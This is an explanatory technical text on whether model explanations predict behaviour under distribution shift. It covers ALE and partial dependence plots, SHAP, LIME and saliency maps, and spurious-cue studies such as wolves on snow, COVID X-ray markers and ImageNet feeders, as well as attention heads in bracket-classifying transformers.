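ALE is still an average, so opposite effects can cancel. For the model x1·x2, the local effect of x1 is x2. If x2 is +1 and −1 equally often at every value of x1, these effects average to zero and the ALE curve is flat, like the partial dependence plot.

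Correlation can give the curve a shape that won't survive a shift. Let x1 and x2 each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be ρ. The average value of x2 at x1 = z is ρz, so the ALE curve for x1 is

ρ(x1² − 1)/2.

With ρ = 0.9, the curve falls where x1 is negative and rises where x1 is positive, while the partial dependence plot is flat. If the features are uncorrelated in the new environment, the average effect of x1 is zero, so the partial dependence plot gives the better forecast. Apley discusses the same function and warns against interpreting either single-feature curve without looking at the interaction.

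ALE curves have other limits when inputs are expected to shift. *NObSP* (2026), which proposes a different way to separate the effects of features, points out that ALE curves do not naturally extend beyond the observed range. Zhu and Apley have also turned the idea into an importance score that follows local effects along paths close to the data. It agreed with permutation importance when the model extrapolated well and was more reliable when the model extrapolated badly. In an additive model, the score is the variance of the feature's own effect, so it depends on how widely the feature varied in training but not on its correlations with other features. In the model x1 + 10·x2, the second feature would therefore again score 1% as much as the first.

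### For and against looking outside the data

Whether a plot should include combinations of input values that never occurred depends on its purpose. Mase, Owen and Seiler argue in *Variable Importance Without Impossible Data* that users can't trust an explanation that relies on unlikely or impossible inputs, because the model learned from very different data. Molnar and colleagues add that averaging over such inputs gives them the same weight as realistic ones, even though the model's predictions for them are much less certain.

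These are good objections if the aim is to describe how the model works in its training environment. In the experiment where only x1 affected y, a high importance score for x2 would wrongly suggest that x2 affected y too, and would exaggerate how much the forest used x2 on ordinary inputs. But the forest does predict 0.5 at (0.9, 0.1), and someone who expects the two features to diverge needs to know this. Molnar and colleagues accept that extrapolation can be the right choice for studying a model's sensitivity outside its training data.

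A plot that stays near the data can miss dangerous behaviour altogether. Return to the two greenhouse thermometers, whose readings always agreed in training and were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose a model has learned

f(x1, x2) = (x1 + x2)/2 + 10·max(0, |x1 − x2| − 0.2).

The second term is zero unless the readings differ by more than 0.2, so the model is perfectly accurate in training. If we calculate ALE with intervals 0.1 wide, the readings it gives the model never differ by more than 0.1. The curve for each thermometer is therefore a straight line with a slope of ½, as it would be for a model that only averaged the two. Yet if one thermometer reads 0.9 and the other 0.1, the model predicts 0.5 + 10 × 0.6 = 6.5, on a scale that ends at 1.

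The partial dependence plot makes the problem obvious. Its value is 1.4 at x1 = 0.5 and 3.15 at x1 = 0.9, because it averages over every possible reading of the other thermometer at each value of x1. These averages are not forecasts for any particular failure, but they would lead an analyst to check the individual curves for what happens when the readings disagree.

Importance scores that avoid extrapolation can be just as misleading. Hooker and Mentch recommend either shuffling a feature only among rows where the other features are similar, or removing the feature and fitting a new model. If two thermometers always agree, both methods give each thermometer a score of zero. Rows with the same x1 also have the same x2, so shuffling x2 among them changes nothing, and a new model can use x1 alone without losing accuracy. But a model that averages the two readings, (x1 + x2)/2, depends entirely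 on these inputs, and if the second thermometer fails and reads zero, the model's prediction falls by half. Ordinary shuffling gives each thermometer a positive score, equivalent to a typical error of about 0.2.

Weaker correlations cause the same problem. Zhu and Apley show that in a linear model where two features have weight β and correlation ρ, the total effect of each is β²(1 − ρ²). With a weight of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, that is 0.19. An independent feature with the same variance but half the weight scores 0.25 and ranks higher. The correlated features correctly score low because each adds little information once the other is known, but the score doesn't show how the model will respond to inputs where the correlation no longer holds.

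Baniecki and colleagues took neural networks trained on six datasets and added random noise to their weights, one layer at a time, starting from the output layer. A useful description of a network should change when its weights change drastically, but in many cases the ALE curves changed significantly less than the partial dependence curves. An ALE curve that looks the same after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the new network will behave like the old one.

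When a shift is expected, plotting both partial dependence and ALE is better than following the standard advice to replace the first with the second. A large difference between the two curves is a reason to examine the model's predictions for novel combinations of inputs. The analyst still has to decide which combinations could occur. For example, a thermometer could realistically break, but a pregnant man in the shuffled medical data is usually just a product of the method.

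### How much the curve would change with another fit

You can't tell from a single response curve how much it depends on the training sample or random seed. Molnar and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome that depends on only nine of ten features. They fitted a random forest to 100 rows and plotted its partial dependence on the feature that has no effect. They then calculated ten more curves in each of two ways, to answer two different questions.

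In the first set of curves, they kept the same forest and changed the rows used for averaging. The spread of these curves shows how precisely the analyst has calculated the average for that forest. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) mentions a common version, the *bootstrap*, in which the analyst repeatedly draws rows from the data with replacement and recalculates the curve.

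In the second, Molnar and colleagues generated new data and fitted a new forest each time, so the curves also show how much the fitted model would vary. With real data, the analyst usually can't collect a new training set for every fit, but can approximate one by drawing rows from the existing set with replacement. The analyst then fits a model to each sample, using a different random seed each time. Plotting the range that contains, for example, the middle 90% of the curves gives a *refit band*.

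The refit band shows which parts of the curve the training data don't determine, and so where the model is more likely to be wrong. It doesn't measure uncertainty about what a particular fitted model will output, since that model's own curve already shows this. If someone plans to retrain the model before using it, the band directly forecasts the range of the retrained model's outputs.

Apley's second experiment shows that the kind of curve used for the band matters. He generated 50 datasets from y = x1 + x2² plus noise, again with x2 close to x1, and fitted a small neural network to each. In cross-validation, the networks all explained between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variation. Their ALE curves were all close to the true effects, but many of their partial dependence curves were so inaccurate that Apley considered them of little use for understanding those effects.

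That is a strong argument for ALE if the aim is to learn how x1 and x2 affect y. For predicting behaviour after a shift, though, the disagreement between the partial dependence curves is useful because it shows that the networks had learned nearly the same function where there were data and different functions elsewhere. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. A band of ALE curves would have hidden this difference and made the networks look interchangeable.

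A narrow band can also give false reassurance, because the fitting method can make the same arbitrary choice every time. For the two thermometers, ridge regression with a very small penalty gives (x1 + x2)/2 on every refit, so the band has no width. Comparing several types of model can expose some of these choices, as comparing the additive model with the boosted trees did for black grouse.

The person presenting the plots may also have a stake in what they show. Under guidance for US insurance regulators, companies that set prices with tree-based models should provide plots of how each feature relates to the outcome. Xin and colleagues showed that a developer can build a model so that its partial dependence plots look harmless while almost all of its discriminatory predictions remain.

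## Can explanations of single predictions reveal cues that will fail elsewhere?

Response curves work best for features with a fixed meaning, such as temperature or age. A pixel has no fixed meaning, because it may show fur in one photograph and snow in the next. For images and text, researchers more often use a *local explanation*, which tries to identify the parts of a single input that drove the model's prediction. If the explanation highlights a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, there is a specific reason to worry that the model will do worse at other hospitals.

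### How LIME, SHAP and saliency maps work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced *LIME*, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It approximates the model near one input with a simple weighted sum. For a photograph, it works as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
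3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Fit a weighted sum g that predicts the model's output f from which patches are present, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original.

The fit minimises

Σ exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) · (f(z) − g(z))²,

where the sum runs over the altered copies z, D(x, z) is the distance between a copy and the original x, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. LIME also limits how many patches can have a non-zero weight, so that a person can take in the result. For text, it removes words instead of greying out patches.

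*SHAP* uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. As Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) explain in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the players here are the features and the payout is the prediction. The SHAP value of feature i is

φ_i = average over all orderings of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S is the set of features that come before i in the ordering, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S take their values from the input.

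For example, suppose a model's score for "horse" depends on whether a photograph shows a horse and whether it has a photographer's tag in the corner. The score is 0 for a reference photograph with neither, 0.8 with only the horse, 0.6 with only the tag, and 1 with both. To explain the score of 1, we add the horse and the tag to the reference in both possible orders. If the horse comes first, adding the tag raises the score from 0.8 to 1. If the tag comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 0.6. The tag's SHAP value is therefore (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4, and the horse's is (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6. The two values add up to 1, the full difference between the photograph's score and the reference's. With many reference inputs, the analyst can repeat the calculation for each one and average the results. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that this is correct for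 the version of SHAP used here.

A *gradient saliency map* doesn't need altered copies of the input. For each pixel i, it shows |∂f/∂x_i|, the rate at which the output changes as the pixel's brightness changes slightly. There are several variants:

- *SmoothGrad* averages the gradient over copies of the image with random noise added.
- *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, often a black image, to the input. It then multiplies the result for each pixel by the difference between the pixel's actual and baseline values.
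- *Layer-wise relevance propagation* starts from the output and divides it among the activations in each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels.

These methods all produce a heat map that an analyst can lay over the image. The plain gradient describes only how the output responds to very small changes in the input, so when the two greenhouse thermometers agree, it doesn't show the penalty for disagreement. The ALE curves didn't show this penalty either.

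### Interventional and conditional SHAP

The definition of SHAP doesn't specify how to fill in the features outside S. *Interventional* SHAP draws their values from the training data without regard to the values of the features in S. *Conditional* (or observational) SHAP draws only values that occur together with those in S.

In the greenhouse example, the two thermometers always agreed in training, with an average reading of 0.5. Suppose the model uses only the first thermometer, f = x1, and predicts 0.9 at the input (0.9, 0.9). When S contains only x2, interventional SHAP calculates v(S) by drawing x1 from all the training readings, which gives 0.5. Knowing x2 makes no difference, so the second thermometer gets a value of 0. Conditional SHAP uses only training rows where x2 = 0.9, and x1 is also 0.9 in those rows, so v(S) = 0.9. The second thermometer then gets (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2, although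 the model ignores it. The table shows the values for three models at the same input.

| Model | Interventional SHAP (x1, x2) | Conditional SHAP (x1, x2) | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.4, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 | 1 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5 |
| x2 | 0, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0 |

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) calls interventional values true to the model and conditional values true to the data, and argues that the choice should depend on the application. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) recommends interventional values for exploring the effect of changing the inputs. Predicting what a particular model will do when the thermometers disagree requires interventional values, because conditional values can't distinguish these three models.

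Researchers still disagree about which version should be standard. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost all uses, because conditional values treat association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for managing risk. They object that the interventional version runs the model on inputs that never occur, which is also the objection to shuffling correlated features. The choice again depends on whether the analyst expects the features to stop being correlated.

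### Snow, message headers and a source tag

In the best-known demonstration of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

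The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Both mistakes were consistent with a reliance on snow, which may be why almost half the students suspected it before seeing the explanations. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look.

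Ribeiro and colleagues came closer to a real forecast with a text classifier. They trained it on an old collection of internet discussions to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94.0% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them about atheism, but there was no reason to expect the same pattern on ordinary websites.

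The researchers trained a second classifier after removing many such features by hand. They then tested both on 819 web pages about each subject:

| Classifier | Held-back posts | New websites |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Someone choosing by test score would have picked the wrong classifier. People with no training in machine learning usually picked the right one after seeing explanations of the classifiers' predictions on a few posts. But the explanations did not show how much accuracy would drop, and even the cleaned classifier lost almost 20 percentage points.

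Researchers often call this kind of failure a *Clever Hans* effect. Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to his questioners' facial expressions (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

One of the clearest cases comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared a deep neural network with an older kind of image classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. Both scored well on horses. Heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation showed that the network's predictions depended mainly on the horse and rider, while the older classifier's depended mainly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a previously unnoticed tag naming their source.

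The researchers then checked the heat maps by editing pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" predictions but barely changed the network's. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

Reading heat maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed a method called SpRAy, which groups the heat maps for a whole class by similarity. An analyst then needs to look at only a few groups. For the older classifier's horse pictures, there were four:

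- the horse and its rider
- the source tag in upright pictures
- the source tag in wide pictures
- hurdles and other signs of horse riding.

SpRAy also exposed a fault in the deep network, which had seemed to be the sound model. The network needed square images, so the software padded the edges of images that weren't square. The padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a cue. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

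### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

The horse experiments used edited pictures, whereas DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, compared heat maps with a model's performance on data from different hospitals. They copied the design of several published systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In the training data for those systems, the positive and negative images came from different places, so any consistent difference between the sources revealed which images were positive.

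Their first dataset had this problem. It combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly cropped from scientific publications, with 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. The second combined 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays from one region of Spain. A network trained on the first dataset did well on held-back images from it, but lost half of its predictive performance on the second. A network trained on the second dataset also did much worse when tested on the first, although the second had seemed much less likely to contain such cues.

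Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where real signs of the disease appear. But they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, and these letters differed in style between the positive and negative sources. The maps sometimes highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart as well.

DeGrave and colleagues confirmed that the letters mattered by swapping them between images. Letters typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and letters typical of negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image, where they appeared more often in positive images, also raised the predicted odds.

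The researchers also tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models generalised just as badly. The drop also remained when they counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so a difference in how the two datasets defined the disease is a less likely cause.

This is good evidence about why the models failed, but the researchers looked at the maps only after measuring the drop. They did not use the maps to predict the size of the drop, and there is no obvious way to do so. The maps could have shown in advance that the letters were a risk, since anyone familiar with X-rays knows that other hospitals use different markers.

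Later work has checked the data directly for suspected cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether a particular property, such as sharpness or contrast, separates positive X-rays from negative ones. Both sharpness and contrast did in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists assembled, but neither did in three collections that medical professionals curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes reliance on such shortcuts as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically usable models.

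### Predicting errors across ImageNet

The strongest evidence that inspection can predict errors comes from Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for spurious cues, used the results to predict particular mistakes, and then checked for those mistakes in new photographs. They called a cue *harmful* if it was enough to produce the class label without the object. For example, many ImageNet photographs of hummingbirds show a feeder, so a network may label a photograph "hummingbird" when it shows only a feeder.

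Their method combines examples with the network's internal activations. The network's score for a class is a weighted sum of the activations in its last hidden layer, plus a constant. The analyst first calculates each activation's contribution to that sum for every training image of the class. *Principal component analysis* then finds the main patterns in which these contributions vary together. The score becomes

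score = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … + constant,

where each α is the contribution of one pattern to the score of one image. For hummingbirds, one of the patterns corresponded to feeders. A feeder was visible in 15% of the training images, and another 15% showed part of one.

To find out whether a pattern might be harmful, the researchers started from a plain grey image and changed its pixels to make that pattern's α as large as possible. If the result looked like a feeder with no bird, and the network confidently labelled it a hummingbird, they could predict that the network would make the same mistake on real photographs of feeders. This step needed a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its inputs, because the process produces meaningless noise with an ordinary network.

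From the 128 strongest patterns for each class, software selected the ten whose generated images the network labelled most confidently. A researcher then looked at each generated image, the five training images with the highest α, and heat maps for all of them. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. A second person checked the results, leaving 322 spurious cues in 233 classes.

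Neuhaus and colleagues then searched OpenImages, a separate collection of 9 million photographs, for pictures that showed a cue without the object. Four different networks made the predicted mistakes:

- They labelled feeders as hummingbirds, even when there was a bee on the feeder and "bee" was one of the available classes.
- They labelled graffiti as freight trains' cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas.
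- They labelled fountains with a jet of water as fireboats.

Three of these networks had not been used to find the cues. The researchers concluded that the mistakes come mainly from the training images, which all four networks shared. A cue found in one network can therefore help predict mistakes in another network trained on the same data.

The search shows that these mistakes occur but doesn't measure how often. The researchers ranked the photographs by how strongly they activated the suspicious pattern and kept only those that all four networks misclassified. For some classes, they also searched a photo-sharing site for the cue by name. A random photograph of a feeder might be much less likely to fool the networks.

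To compare more networks, Neuhaus and colleagues built a dataset called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. They included only photographs that at least two of the original four networks mislabeled and that two people confirmed did not contain the object. Each network's score is an AUC, the probability that it gives a higher class probability to a real example of the class than to a photograph of the cue alone. A network that ignored the cues would score close to 1.

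| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50, used to find the cues | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | A larger version of ImageNet first | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| EVA-G | Larger image collections first | 89.8% | 0.919 |

The original ResNet-50's score is unfairly low because that model was used to select the photographs. VOLO-D5 and EVA-G were not used for selection, but both still ranked the cue above the real object in about one comparison in ten. Training on the larger ImageNet helped, partly because it has separate classes for feeders, flags and eucalyptus, but the problem remained severe for some classes.

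The researchers also checked that the suspicious patterns contributed to the mistakes by subtracting a pattern's contribution whenever it raised a class score. This increased the ResNet-50's mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and reduced its ImageNet accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Some of the lost accuracy came from pictures where the object wasn't visible and the original network had used the cue to classify them correctly.

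A class with no marked cue may still have one that the search missed. An earlier search of ImageNet examined the five most important individual units for each class and missed the hummingbird feeder, which Neuhaus and colleagues found in the same network by looking at patterns across units. Their method could also have missed cues, and nobody knows how many.

### When the inspector doesn't know which cue to look for

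In these cases, researchers found a cue and then showed that it mattered. We can't use such cases to estimate how often an inspection would miss a cue, because missed cues go unreported. To measure this, researchers have planted cues in the training data and checked whether explanations reveal them.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. Shown only the backgrounds, the network predicted the matching animal 97% of the time, so it had learned to use them. Most of the 15 explanation methods they tested gave a lot of weight to the background. But when 54 people saw predictions and heat maps from dog-breed classifiers, some recommended the one that relied on backgrounds. For models with other faults, people mostly relied on the predicted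 labels.

Two further results from this study are reasons not to trust a heat map just because it looks sensible. Some methods, including guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map, produced nearly the same map after the researchers replaced the weights in the network's later layers with random numbers. A map that hardly depends on those weights can't show what the network learned there. The researchers also made maps for pictures of clothing, using one network trained on clothing and others trained on quite different images. The maps often looked alike because the outline of the clothing stood out in all of them, but for most methods the different networks' rankings of the pixels were almost uncorrelated.

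Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations when the inspector doesn't know the cue. In X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they linked one class to a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the cue only if adding it to images of other classes changed the prediction to the linked class more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they used normal models where this happened less than 10% of the time.

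When the inspector knew about the tag and looked at images that contained it, the heat maps usually highlighted it. The researchers scored how closely each map resembled an ideal map with all its weight on the tag, counting scores above 0.75 as highly similar. For hand X-rays, the scores ranged from 0.65 for the plain gradient to 0.81 for guided backpropagation. But guided backpropagation's maps had barely changed when the earlier study randomised the later layers.

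If the inspector looked only at images without the tag, the maps gave no clear sign of the problem. A heat map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. The maps did differ somewhat between the normal and tag-reliant models, with a similarity of only 0.37 for the plain gradient, but an inspector usually has no normal model to compare against.

Heat maps also gave false alarms. On tagged photographs of dogs, the plain gradient's map for a *normal* model had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map for a tag-reliant model, while the map for the model that did rely on the tag scored 0.71. A sharp, high-contrast tag can therefore stand out in a heat map even if the model doesn't use it.

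All the methods struggled with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. Ribeiro and colleagues had described a similar limit of LIME. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", LIME can't show why, because it explains a prediction by highlighting patches of the image, and the sepia tone covers the whole image.

In a study with 200 participants, those who didn't know about the cue never conclusively rejected the model that relied on it, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who had been warned about the cue, only users of TCAV conclusively rejected the model. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as "hospital tag", so someone has to think of the right concept first.

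*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more positive conclusion, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. It proposes another way to measure this, which allows all types of explanation to be compared. Results for text are also mixed. Adebayo and colleagues cite similar experiments by Bastings and others, who found that a method's usefulness depended on the task, the cue and the dataset.

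### Why equal attributions can hide opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give a mathematical reason for some of these failures. Their theorems cover methods with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have:

- *Completeness*: the values for all the features add up to f(x) minus the average prediction over the baseline inputs.
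- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's value depends only on its own function.

Suppose someone uses a feature's value to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near an input, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". By the theorem, their worst-case accuracies on the two kinds of model can't add up to more than 100%. Tossing a coin achieves the same total, with 50% for each.

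The result has two main assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and some baseline inputs lie outside the range in question. Second, the model family is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second assumption, but linear models don't, and for them the methods give the right answer.

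The proof works by changing the model far from the input. Suppose a loan applicant earns 40,000 and wants to know whether earning 41,000 would improve her score. Her current score is 0.5, and the baseline is an income of 60,000, where the score is 0.7. With only one feature, completeness fixes the value for income at 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. The value is the same whether the score rises to 0.55 at 41,000 or falls to 0.45 there before rising again. If the score at 60,000 were 0.3 instead, the value would be +0.2, even if the scores near the applicant's income stayed the same. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features, since it also has to hold for a model that ignores all but one of them.

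The same loss of information affects spurious cues. The horse classifier described earlier gave 0.8 for a horse alone and 0.6 for a tag alone. Compare it with a second model that gives 0.2 for a horse alone and 0 for a tag alone:

| Photograph | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Horse only | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Tag only | 0.6 | 0 |
| Horse and tag | 1 | 1 |

Both models have SHAP values of 0.6 for the horse and 0.4 for the tag when both are present, yet they make different mistakes. With a threshold of 0.5, the first model recognises horses without tags but mistakes a tagged car for a horse. The second classifies the car correctly but misses every horse without a tag. SHAP correctly shows that the tag matters to both models, but an analyst would still have to run them on the other photographs to find out which mistakes it causes.

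The theorem concerns the worst case in a flexible family of models, which training may not produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested the methods on networks trained on eight standard datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether its attribution predicted the direction or size of the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, where the networks may have been simpler, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

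The image result is less relevant to spurious cues than it might appear, because each feature was a single pixel. A hospital tag covers many pixels, and removing them all changes the image much more than removing one. But the theorem also extends to groups of features, so grouping the pixels doesn't restore a guarantee.

### Following a suspicion with a test

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs instead of trying to infer the results from an attribution. They consider a model whose output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. The question is whether some change of up to δ in one feature can move the output by at least ε. After n randomly chosen tests, the probability of detecting such an effect is at least

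1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

with no false alarms. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tests give a probability of 92%. But the cost rises exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, the researchers estimate that about 20,000 tests are needed for a probability of just over 90%, and an image has many thousands of pixels.

A local explanation is most useful for choosing what to test. Once a heat map has led someone to suspect the source tag, they can paste the tag onto a car and look at the prediction, without searching through every possible change to the image. The test provides the evidence, so the heat map doesn't have to be a reliable guide to the model's behaviour. It only has to lead to the right test often enough to be worth the effort.

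The test needs a comparison, because an edited image is unfamiliar to the model and the output may change for that reason alone. DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches as well as the markers. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested two classifiers on images with the tag removed and found that only one was affected. Neuhaus and colleagues avoided editing by finding real photographs of the cue.

People are more likely to notice a suspicious cue when they look at many examples together. If a fifth of horse pictures have a tag, someone who looks at five random pictures has a 33% chance of seeing no tags. With 20 pictures, the chance is about 1%. If a cue appears in only 1% of pictures, someone who looks at 100 random ones still has a 37% chance of missing it. Grouping heat maps or internal patterns across the whole class makes a rare cue easier to find, as it did for the blue padding and the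 hummingbird feeders. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly selected examples whose explanations covered as many important features as possible, which helped people choose the better text classifier.

Even then, a person has to recognise that a feature is spurious. This is easy when the feature is a feeder without a bird, but harder when it is a slight difference in contrast between two hospitals' X-rays. No one can spot a cue that appears in none of the available images. The planted-cue experiments are therefore still a reason to limit what we conclude from a clean set of heat maps.

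*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete when equally good models use those features differently. In the thermometer example, a faithful ranking puts the first thermometer ahead for the model x1 and behind for the model x2. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete one must rank one thermometer above the other. When forecasting the behaviour of one particular model, the sensible choice is to give up stability and repeat the inspection after every retraining.

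The experiments described here used image and text classifiers from 2022 or earlier, so their exact scores don't apply to current models. The 2026 tests of image-text models showed that the problem remains. Biderman and colleagues argue that explaining why a finished model gave a particular answer is useful in practice but limited as science, and that researchers should ask why training produced the behaviour. The ImageNet results give this view some support, since tracing a cue to the training images helped predict the mistakes of several networks.

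Even a confirmed cue may keep working in a new environment. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at new hospitals as well as the original ones. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the original hospital and a new one, a model can use sex as a shortcut at both without a drop in its score. It could still fail at a third hospital where the difference is reversed, even though it had passed a test on outside data.

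## Do patterns inside neural networks predict which ones will generalise?

A heat map explains one prediction at a time. Some researchers instead study a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output, for signs of how it will behave more generally.

The usual way to search for such a sign is to compare many networks:

1. Train many networks that score about equally well in-distribution.
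2. Calculate an internal measure for each network, usually from familiar inputs.
3. Test the networks on out-of-distribution inputs with known answers.
4. Check whether the measure goes with the test results.

A measure that passes is a *correlational marker*. Analysts need the labelled data in step 3 only to discover the marker. They can then calculate it for another network and make a forecast without those data.

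### Bracket strings that fit two rules

Li and colleagues used this method on 270 small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Each network had to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fitted the training data equally well:

- *Counting*: a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- *Nesting*: a string is true if, in addition, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point along it.

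Half the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a network could label them all correctly by learning either rule. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings, such as `)(()`, that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were not properly nested. The counting rule labels these strings true, while the nesting rule labels them false. A network's nesting accuracy is the percentage it labels false.

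The networks differed in their number of layers (one, two or three), their random seeds and the strength of *weight decay*, a penalty that keeps the weights small. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary held-back strings. On the test strings, 66 networks had a nesting accuracy of exactly 0%, 28 reached at least 90%, and many fell in between. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the training data sometimes moved nesting accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

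### Attention heads that track depth

To look for a sign of the nesting rule, Li and colleagues examined the networks' *attention heads*. At each position i in a string, a head takes a weighted average of information from that position and the earlier ones:

output at i = a(i, 1)·v(1) + a(i, 2)·v(2) + … + a(i, i)·v(i).

Here v(j) is the information at position j, and a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. The attention values are positive and add up to 1. The researchers looked at the attention from the end of the string, where the network outputs its answer.

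They compared this attention with the *depth* at each bracket, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets so far. A string with equal numbers of brackets is properly nested only if its depth never falls below zero. For the example above, the depths are:

| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention (invented) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

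A head *tracks depth* on a string if some threshold separates its attention to brackets at negative depth from its attention to all the others, whichever group gets more. In the table, any threshold between 0.1 and 0.5 does this. A depth-tracking head must track depth on at least 80% of the strings that contain both negative and non-negative depths. Both rules label every such string in the training data false, so the definition doesn't use any string on which the rules disagree.

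Networks with at least one head that tracked depth on familiar strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the test strings. One-layer networks had no such heads, and none of them learned nesting. Depth-tracking heads also helped predict nesting accuracy among networks with the same number of layers and the same weight decay. In every such group with accuracies both above and below 50%, the median accuracy of networks without a depth-tracking head was no higher than the lower quartile for networks with one.

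The heads' behaviour on familiar strings predicted the network's answers on the test strings better than it predicted the heads' own behaviour there. Of the heads that tracked depth on familiar strings, 23% no longer met the definition of depth-tracking on the test strings. Most of the depth-tracking heads were *sign-matching*, meaning that they attended more to negative depths if the string ended at a negative depth, and more to non-negative depths otherwise. The test strings all end at depth zero, so these heads should have attended more to non-negative depths, but 25% of them did the opposite.

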